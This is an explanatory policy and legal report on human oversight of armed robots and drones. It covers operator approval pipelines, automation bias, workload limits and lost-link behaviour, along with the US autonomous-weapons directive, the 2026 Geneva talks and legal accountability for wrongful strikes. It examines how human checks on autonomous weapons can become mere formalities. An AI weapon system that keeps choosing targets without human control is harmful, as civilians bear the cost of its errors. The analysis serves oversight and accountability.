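Earlier military projects had used or proposed a division of labour like the one at Fort Knox. Fox News describes an Army test in which four robots, converted from old M113 troop carriers, fired when people told them to. Two control vehicles, built from gutted Bradley fighting vehicles, ran the robots. Defense Media Network describes an earlier DARPA plan for unmanned aircraft that would find and identify targets, then recommend coordinated actions for one supervisor to approve or disapprove. At the time, each aircraft usually had a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts.

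### What happens before the operator says yes

An approval comes late in a sequence that runs roughly like this:

1. Detection: a camera or heat sensor picks out something that differs from its background.
2. Classification: software gives it a label, such as "armoured vehicle", often with a confidence score.
3. Presentation: the control station shows the operator a picture, the label and a position, perhaps with a suggested weapon.
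4. Decision: the operator approves, refuses or asks for another look.
5. Release: the approval travels back over the link, and the weapon fires or the drone takes off.

The operator controls only the fourth step, after the first three have narrowed the choice. The operator can refuse a target, but only based on what the screen shows. If the software crops the picture tightly around a truck, the operator won't see two children standing ten metres away. The operator may correctly judge that the truck is military and still approve a strike that kills the children.

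An operator who reads the label "armoured vehicle" before looking at the picture starts from the computer's answer, as the Patriot crews did, and automation bias makes that answer hard to reject. The control station could instead show the picture first, ask the operator to name the object, and only then reveal the software's label. This would add several seconds for each target.

Satellite images can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose that one object in ten at places like this hillside is an enemy vehicle, so the odds are 1 to 9. A satellite image that points to this spot makes an enemy nine times more likely, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. The vehicle's camera then adds evidence of the same strength:

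1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1 (90%)

If the software has already combined both sources, it will report 90 per cent. An operator who sees this figure next to the satellite image may count the image a second time, multiplying the odds by nine again to reach 81 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent. The operator would then believe the chance of a mistake is about one in eighty when it is actually one in ten. The screen should therefore show which sources went into the score.

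Approving a coordinated plan is riskier than approving one shot. If a plan covers four targets and the software has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each, the chance that it is right about all four is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. A single approval would then include at least one wrong target almost one time in five. An operator who approves each target separately can reject a doubtful one, but has to make four decisions instead of one.

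The scene also keeps changing after the decision. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes about 14 seconds to cover 270 metres, during which a person can walk 20 metres, into or out of the blast area. An approval should therefore apply to one object in one place and expire after a few seconds. Otherwise, a vehicle that loses sight of the first target and detects a second could attack the second under the earlier approval. With a drone, the operator can keep watching and call off the attack if the link holds and no other vehicle needs attention.

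### How many vehicles one person can oversee

Roboticists estimate this number with a formula called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich set out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably with no attention from the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. The formula is:

vehicles ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

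If a vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 vehicles, the number at Fort Knox. While the first vehicle works alone, the operator has time to give the other three 20 seconds each.

These times are invented, and the result is an upper limit. With four vehicles, the operator is busy every second and has no time even to answer the radio. The vehicles' requests also have to arrive one at a time, at even intervals. If two vehicles send requests at once, one waits 20 seconds. If all four do, as they may when they come over a ridge and detect the same enemy column, the last one waits a minute.

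Combat shortens neglect time because more happens in each minute. If neglect time falls to 10 seconds, the formula gives 10 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.5, so the operator can properly look after one vehicle, and the other three have to stop, hide or be handed to another supervisor.

The next table assumes that requests arrive at random. It uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times vary around their averages and the operator handles requests in the order they arrive. Interaction still averages 20 seconds.

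| Vehicles | Requests that find the operator busy (60 s neglect) | Average wait | Requests that find the operator busy (10 s neglect) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 s | 0% | 0 s |
| 2 | 25% | 5 s | 67% | 13 s |
| 3 | 47% | 12 s | 92% | 31 s |
| 4 | 65% | 21 s | 99% | 50 s |

Even in the calm case, an operator of four vehicles is busy with something else when two out of three requests arrive. In combat, the average wait is 50 seconds, by which time the picture that prompted the request may be useless.

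Operators can raise these numbers simply by hurrying. If the operator spends 5 seconds on each request instead of 20, the formula gives 60 ÷ 5 + 1 = 13 vehicles. The formula doesn't account for whether the operator's decisions are correct, so an army that chose its staffing by fan-out alone could triple the number of vehicles per operator and record this as progress. If the operator works more carefully and watches each explosive drone for 14 seconds until it hits, interaction time rises to 34 seconds and the number of vehicles falls to 2.8.

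Experiments on supervising several machines have had mixed results. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to capacity estimates for simulated unmanned aircraft. The number that one person could control dropped by up to 67 per cent, a reduction that would cut four vehicles to about one. Most of the delay occurred because operators lost track of what was going on and didn't notice that an aircraft needed them.

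A much larger trial had a better result. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last experiment of a four-year programme, in which swarms of air and ground robots operated at an urban training site at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's swarm commander there for *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Their estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, and they concluded that one person can deploy a hundred robots.

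The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks differ. A swarm commander can give one order to many robots and leave them to carry it out, but a person approving fire has to look at each target. If each of a hundred robots sent just one request to fire every ten minutes, and each request took 20 seconds to review, every ten minutes would bring 2,000 seconds of work, enough to occupy more than three people full time. The number of robots that someone can send across a town is therefore a poor guide to the number for which they can approve fire.

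### A check or a formality

The US military argues that requiring approval keeps a person in charge. At Fort Knox the operator had to "approve any type of engagement", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Approval is safer than a veto when the operator is overloaded. If the vehicles fired unless the operator vetoed the attack within 20 seconds, many of the requests waiting in the table's last row would become attacks before the operator had looked at them. Approval also identifies a person who chose to fire, and stops obvious errors, such as a cow labelled as a soldier.

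Critics reply that a person who has a few seconds, one cropped picture and three more requests waiting will approve nearly everything, so the approval does little more than put a name in the log. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns air strikes rather than ground robots. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in *'Lavender'* that Israeli intelligence officers had used an AI system to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that analysts must examine each target independently.

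If the officer's description is accurate, the person checking could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but would approve every man it marked. The length of the check matters less than what the person can find out in that time. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an empty field, but it is far too short to establish whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter.

The dispute is partly about facts that armies could measure. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that operators turn down. An operator who never refuses may be approving requests without checking them, or may have excellent software. Even a rate that seems reasonable can mislead. Suppose three operators each receive 1,000 requests, 50 of them for wrong targets.

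| Operator | Refusal rate | Wrong targets refused | Right targets refused | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks carefully | 5% | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two operators have the same refusal rate, but the second prevents hardly more mistakes than the third.

Decision times can help show whether an operator is considering each target, if someone looks at more than the average. An average of six seconds suggests that the operator is thinking about hard cases if it comes from taking three seconds over clear targets and 30 over the doubtful ones, about one in nine. Taking six seconds over every target suggests that the operator may just be trying to get through the queue. If times fall as the queue grows while the targets get no easier, the operator is probably rushing instead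 of judging each target carefully.

The most informative figure is the share of errors the operator catches, but measuring it requires knowing which targets were wrong. A real strike may leave little to examine, so trainers would need something like the reliance drills proposed for command posts, with planted errors such as a friendly vehicle labelled as an enemy or a man with his hands up marked as an attacker. The drills need many planted errors, because an operator who catches all of the first ten could still miss about a quarter in the long run. Showing that the miss rate is probably below 5 per cent takes sixty catches without a miss. Waiting for natural errors would take far longer, since software that is wrong once in a hundred requests makes 60 errors in about 6,000 requests.

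Trainers could then give each operator the same planted errors with one vehicle, then two, then four. If operators catch 90 per cent with two vehicles and 50 per cent with four, the safe number is closer to two, regardless of the fan-out estimate. Trainers should also count the correct targets that operators refuse, because an operator could catch every error by refusing every target, which would leave the troops undefended.

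Results like these go out of date when the software changes. DARPA reports that engineers can now retrain one of RACER's models in a day instead of the usual weeks. That helps when vehicles move to unfamiliar terrain, but if target-recognition software changes as quickly, operators may be supervising a program whose mistakes they have never seen. An army would have to repeat at least part of the test after each major update.

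The US Army has already held a live-fire demonstration, in Germany in November 2026, to compare options for future formations, according to *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026). The demonstration combined coordinated drone strikes, unmanned ground vehicles and existing missile systems. Planting false targets is harder with live ammunition because the control station has to record the operator's approval and block it before it reaches a loaded weapon.

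## What the rules require: the US directive on autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

At Fort Knox the operator had to approve every attack, but the Pentagon's general policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require this for every weapon. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It is an order to the Pentagon's own staff, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the president told the Pentagon to rewrite it. In Geneva, diplomats have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They agreed on a text in September 2026 but have not decided whether any future rules will be binding.

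### Does the directive require a person in the loop?

Many people believe that the US directive on autonomous weapons requires a human in the loop. A Pentagon official claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

That phrase does not appear in the directive. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has a category for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. It also sets out how to get such a weapon approved, which implies that the department has not banned them all.

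The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the UN that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A person might have to look at every target for a machine gun on a UGV in a town, while the captain of a ship might only have to decide when to switch on the automatic mode of a gun that protects it from missiles.

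If a stricter rule required a person to approve every shot, Patriot crews could not use automatic mode against a ballistic missile, even with only seconds to respond. But the flexible rule is hard to break, because almost any weapon can meet it if a commander's decision to launch counts as human judgement.

The official may still have been right about current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out. A practice gives less protection than a rule, because commanders can change it without changing the directive.

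### Three kinds of weapon

The Department of Defense sorts these weapons into three categories, which roughly match a human in the loop, a human on the loop and full autonomy. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets and decide when to fire, as long as an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets. A missile that nobody can recall after launch counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon must let an operator end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The third category covers autonomous weapons without such supervision.

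A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. This distinction can disappear if the attack is delayed. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of its old position, an area of up to 314 square kilometres. A drone that attacks any tank there is close to attacking a whole class of targets, even though an operator selected the original group. After five minutes, the area would be only about 20 square kilometres, so the drones would be much more closely limited to the group the operator chose.

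### Testing and senior review

Both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must undergo realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. When engineers change the software, testers have to check that its critical safety features still work. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming is also a kind of override, but it could take days and would not protect someone the weapon is already targeting.

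The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks. By the rule of thumb used for the SWORDS test hours, testers would need 3,000 attacks without a mistake to show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A major software update could force them to start again. The Pentagon's operational testing office may struggle to do this much testing, since the administration's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

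Three senior officials must normally also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, limits attacks to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or types of target requires a new review.

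Four categories are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

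A new weapon that defended a base as Patriot does could therefore skip the senior review, although Patriot's mistakes killed three allied aircrew. The exemption makes some sense because such weapons have little time to act and usually fire at missiles, but their computers can misidentify a crewed aircraft as a missile.

Under the wording on modes, standing orders that currently keep a person in the loop do not exempt a drone from review if its designers intended it to have an autonomous attack mode. Commanders also need approval to modify an exempt weapon to work outside the exemptions.

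Experiments do not count as fielding, so a demonstration like the one at Fort Knox needs no fielding approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The Army sent SWORDS to Iraq under a different urgent procedure, and the official in charge later blamed haste for its problems.

### When an armed UGV loses its link

The 2012 version of the directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not start attacking targets that no operator had selected if it lost communications. The 2023 version has no separate clause on lost links. It mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only in its definition of failure, which lists them as causes alongside others such as human error and faulty software.

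Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the department says this does not mean removing all risk by "never engaging targets". They must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still letting the weapon do its job. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

The most useful clause for a lost link requires a weapon to complete an attack within the period and area that its commander and operator intended, and within any other limits they set. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A UGV with no link cannot get that input, so it must stop once it can no longer keep within those limits, but this clause alone does not require it to stop sooner. The definitions narrow what it may do, as the table shows.

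| The UGV's weapon | What the 2023 text implies after the link fails |
|---|---|
| An operator selects each target | It may finish attacking a target already selected, but may not choose a new one |
| Software selects drones that attack the vehicle, and an operator supervises | Unclear, because nobody can now step in |
| Software selects targets, and senior officials have approved its use without supervision | It may carry on within the intended time and area |
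| The vehicle has no weapon | The directive does not apply |

The second row matters because defending a UGV against drones is a likely use for automatic fire. A gun used this way can skip the senior review only if it is operator-supervised. On one reading, it loses the exemption when the link fails, so its designers must either make it stop shooting or send it for review. On another, the definition concerns how the weapon was designed, so a temporary loss of supervision changes nothing. The first reading is safer and also more practical for a purchaser, because an enemy who attacks with drones will probably jam the link at the same time, leaving the gun unsupervised when it is most needed.

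### Limits set before the mission

Once an approved autonomous weapon loses its link, the limits its commander set before launch may be the only human control left. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group at the Geneva talks, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, the weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. A time limit, for example, gives little protection if the software can extend it.

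A shorter mission leaves less time for the situation to change. Suppose that a commander has checked that a square kilometre is empty of civilians, and that one civilian enters it every two hours on average. If arrivals are random, the chance that at least one enters during the mission is:

1 − e^(−length of mission ÷ 2 hours)

If people cross the boundary evenly along its length, halving each side of the square also halves the rate at which they enter.

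| Length of mission | Square with 1 km sides | Square with 500 m sides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 12% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 39% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 78% |

A commander who sends the vehicle into the larger square for six hours should therefore expect it to meet a civilian. The software then has to recognise that person as a civilian without a human to check the identification.

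The time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a clock needs neither radio nor satellites. An area limit depends on knowing the vehicle's position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the vehicle's position estimate drifts, so the software should shrink the permitted area as the error grows. The software must also check where the rounds will land, because a UGV 100 metres inside the boundary that fires a heavy machine gun at a target 2 km away can hit a village 1.9 km outside it.

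A limit on types of target works best for objects that are always military. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts a tank or a military radar with a civilian bus used by soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it can be back in civilian service by the time a weapon arrives. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

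Limiting the number of attacks helps when the software keeps making the same error. If it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, a limit of one attack could spare the rest of a convoy. The limit would not save the first ambulance, and it would also prevent the vehicle from attacking again after one correct attack.

Soldiers will resist limits that are too tight to be useful. At 15 km/h, a UGV covers only 2.5 km in ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit that began at launch might run out before the vehicle reached the enemy. A better design would start the time limit when the vehicle enters the area where it may fire, and keep the gun disarmed on the way there and back.

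In 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked whether states accept this kind of indirect control. The question, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, is whether people can exercise judgement and control before the system selects and attacks a target. If they can, carefully chosen limits may be enough; otherwise, someone has to remain involved after launch.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

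On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders wider use of AI in intelligence and war. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The clauses discussed above come from the January 2023 text, so a later revision could change them. The Pentagon's Directives Division website shows which version is in force.

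The rewrite followed other moves to loosen restrictions. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then rejected contract terms that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

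Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the speed of the update. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. This would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff working on civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

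Supporters of faster fielding argue that slow rules also lead to deaths, because soldiers have to do a dangerous job while a machine waits for approval. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy can be out of date six months after officials write it. He thought the rules must take account of what America's adversaries are introducing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and co-wrote the automation-bias experiments described earlier, was not especially worried about an update. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress should write the human role in using force into law.

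The case for fielding machines quickly is strong where soldiers are already dying without them, as at the Ukrainian crossroads. Urgency is a weaker reason to relax the tests, because a commander cannot use a weapon that the troops do not trust. The 2023 directive already allows the review to be waived for urgent needs, so anyone who blames the review for delays should show which weapons it held up and why the waiver was not enough.

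### What the Senate bill would add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. According to Liang, the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

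These are better defined than "appropriate", but they would still need work to cover a UGV that loses its link to the operator. A fail-safe that hands control to a person is useless in that case. The bill would be clearer if it required the weapon to disarm when the link is lost, or stated when it may continue.

The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one had existed in 2007, engineers on later robots could have looked up when the SWORDS gun moved and which part had failed. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually more common than deaths, so engineers can learn from them before anyone dies. The repository would still depend on units reporting their own mistakes.

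The Senate committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and is not an attempt to stop autonomous weapons. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, telling it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's provisions.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

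The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. It has separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and supporters of new rules want one on autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to discuss possible "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether that instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report the following week at a meeting whose transcript was published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the laws of war apply. It requires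 control and human judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and sets out measures for exercising both. It also covers reducing risks during a weapon's life and holding people responsible.

How far that control must extend after launch is disputed. The December 2025 draft said states should make sure that a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. But states kept changing the text for more than eight months, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from the day before adoption. Austria complained after the adoption that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The December clause therefore shows only what the negotiators considered.

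A statement by Türkiye on the last day suggests how reluctant states understood the near-final text. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye wanted the record to show that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, the text also allowed a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person had authorised beforehand. This was one state's interpretation, but Türkiye made clear that it was joining the consensus on that basis.

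The Geneva description of an autonomous weapon is broader than the Pentagon's in one respect. According to In den Bosch, it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. A UGV that could select and attack targets by itself would be covered even if its makers meant an operator to choose every target. The Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on how a weapon is intended to function. The Geneva wording is harder to evade, but it could also cover many weapons that armies use only under close control.

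The ICRC had called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but thought it lacked two important limits: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and an earlier restriction, since removed, to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people autonomously without a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was good enough to begin negotiations.

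### Who wants a treaty

By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Midway through the November review conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of this effort. They argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria also warned that differing national interpretations could undermine those laws.

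Russia told the September meeting that existing law already applies fully to AI weapons and that it had seen no convincing argument for extra restrictions. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which is possible if they identify targets better than tired or frightened soldiers. That benefit is no reason to reject all common rules, since a treaty could permit the uses in which the weapons perform well and ban the others.

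The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Türkiye did not want the group's work to be a step towards any binding agreement. India and Israel were also among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, cited in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In September, Britain and China welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that states could agree on, but did not commit themselves to a treaty.

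### The November conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks ran past their Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the central proposal shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International and favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are enough to show that the proposal shrank.

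| Time | What the proposal would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

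The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty gave way, and the expert group received a mandate to work on the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make the text a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that states wanting rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

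Governments have worked outside the convention before, when they agreed the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those countries would not bind the armies that build many of these weapons, but it could bind their partners and make the weapons harder to sell or to use in joint operations. Continuing the talks in Geneva keeps the major powers involved, but each of them can refuse the result in 2028, as it refused negotiations in 2026.

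### Must a machine still be stoppable after launch?

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that operators have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". AI in weapons must also follow a principle that includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the directive does not require that a person be able to do this at every moment. It allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises and missiles that nobody can recall. Once the link to the operator has failed, the main safeguard is the requirement that the weapon end an attack it cannot complete within its limits.

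The December draft in Geneva was more direct, but its "and/or" let a state choose a self-deactivating weapon instead of one that a person could stop. It was also a recommendation, since states "should" take these measures. One delegation objected to stronger wording under which people would keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", according to a United Nations transcript. It argued that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and that a person could not intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

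The objection is right about a single interception, but a person may still be able to stop the weapon before it fires again. Ten days passed between the Patriot shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18, and the order that stopped batteries from deciding for themselves when to fire came only after the second. A rule could let an air-defence weapon complete an attack already under way but require that a person be able to prevent further attacks.

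Even that modest rule would have a large effect on an armed UGV. Suppose the link fails five minutes into a 30-minute mission. If the rule requires both that a person can stop the vehicle and that the vehicle can deactivate itself, it has to disarm as soon as it loses contact. If either is enough, it can go on choosing targets for the remaining 25 minutes, until its timer runs out.

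## Who answers for a wrongful shooting: an imagined case and a real precedent

In one imagined case, an armed UGV keeps choosing targets after its link fails, and kills the wrong people. No such case is publicly known, so lawyers and philosophers argue from invented ones. The nearest real precedent is from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. A court convicted only the car's safety driver.

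### Two farmers and a pipe

An army has approved a UGV to attack soldiers who carry anti-tank weapons, for 30 minutes, within one square kilometre of farmland. The commander knows from the test report that the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier once in 500 encounters. A drone check of the area shows no civilians, so the commander orders the launch. Five minutes into the mission the link fails, and the approved settings let the vehicle carry on. Ten minutes later two farmers walk down a track carrying an irrigation pipe. The software classifies the pipe as a missile launcher, and the vehicle shoots them both dead.

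The operator, the commander, the maker and the state all helped to cause these deaths. But Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing a death, which is a matter of fact, from legal responsibility, which also depends on who ought to bear it. To convict a commander or programmer, a prosecutor still has to show intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard when the machine did something nobody expected.

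### The operator and the commander

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty under which the International Criminal Court tries war crimes, normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to kill civilians, or known that civilians would die "in the ordinary course of events". The operator in the farm case started a tested weapon in an area that looked empty, and could do nothing after the link failed. A prosecutor would need evidence that the operator knew the farmers were coming, such as a radio message.

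Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. A soldier who had personally aimed at the farmers, honestly believing the pipe was a launcher, could use this defence too, so human mistakes can also go unpunished.

Some courts require less. In *War Torts*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, Crootof (2016) notes that war crimes tribunals have also convicted people for recklessness. The ICRC describes a reckless person as someone who is unsure of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Any commander who uses a weapon with a known error rate accepts some possibility of a mistake, so a court would have to consider how large the risk was and why the commander took it.

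With an error rate of one in 500, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is:

1 − e^(−civilians met ÷ 500)

| Mission | Civilians the vehicle meets on average | Chance of a mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on farmland, with one civilian arriving every two hours | 0.25 | 0.05% |
| 6 hours on the same farmland | 3 | 0.6% |
| A village on market day | 200 | 33% |

Sending the vehicle to the market would be reckless on almost any definition, but recklessness would be hard to prove if the commander sent it for half an hour onto farmland that a drone had just checked. National law can go further than international law. American military law, for example, punishes culpable negligence that causes an unlawful death. A commander who launched the vehicle without looking at the drone pictures might face a court-martial even if no international court would convict.

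Another route is command responsibility, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or report them for investigation. The rule supports commanders' wider duty, described in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, to prevent and punish breaches of the laws of war.

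In the farm case, this route fails because no subordinate committed a crime. The operator had no criminal intent, and a machine cannot have any. The commander also could not control the vehicle once the link had failed, or punish it afterwards.

It is also unclear what a commander should have known. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether one UGV's shooting of a civilian would put commanders on notice about that vehicle alone or about every vehicle with the same programming. The second answer makes more sense, because identical copies of software make identical mistakes. A commander who had read about a similar shooting the week before and sent out vehicles running the same software, unchanged, could be directly guilty of recklessness, even without Article 28.

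The prosecutor may also have to connect the commander's failure to the deaths. Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes some doubt about this requirement in earlier cases, but the Rome Statute covers only crimes committed "as a result of" the failure. If the commander skipped the drone check, the defence could argue that it would not have found the farmers anyway, because they arrived 15 minutes into the mission.

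Some lawyers would make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, would extend responsibility to the officials who buy a weapon, if they should have foreseen that the legal review would miss its failures. His proposal would fit the farm case if the testers had never tried the software on people carrying pipes. Crootof objects that fatal accidents are so common in war that punishing negligence would make every commander a war criminal, and prosecutors would then seem to choose cases for political reasons. Her objection applies less to national courts, which already try soldiers for careless killings.

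### The maker

The farmers' families could sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. They would have to show that an unreasonably dangerous design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings caused the deaths. An error once in 500 encounters is not clearly a defect, because the army knew the figure and accepted it. The families would have a better case if engineers had seen the software mistaking pipes for launchers and had not told the army. South Africa's defence minister made a similar accusation against the maker of the Lohatlha gun.

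Two Supreme Court decisions limit such claims in the United States. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash. The co-pilot's father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

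1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

An official can approve the drawing of a hatch, but trained software has millions of numerical settings that nobody chose individually. If the army asked only for software that recognises anti-tank weapons and left the training to the company, the families could argue that the government never approved the feature that failed. The company would have a stronger defence if the army had chosen the training pictures and approved the error rate.

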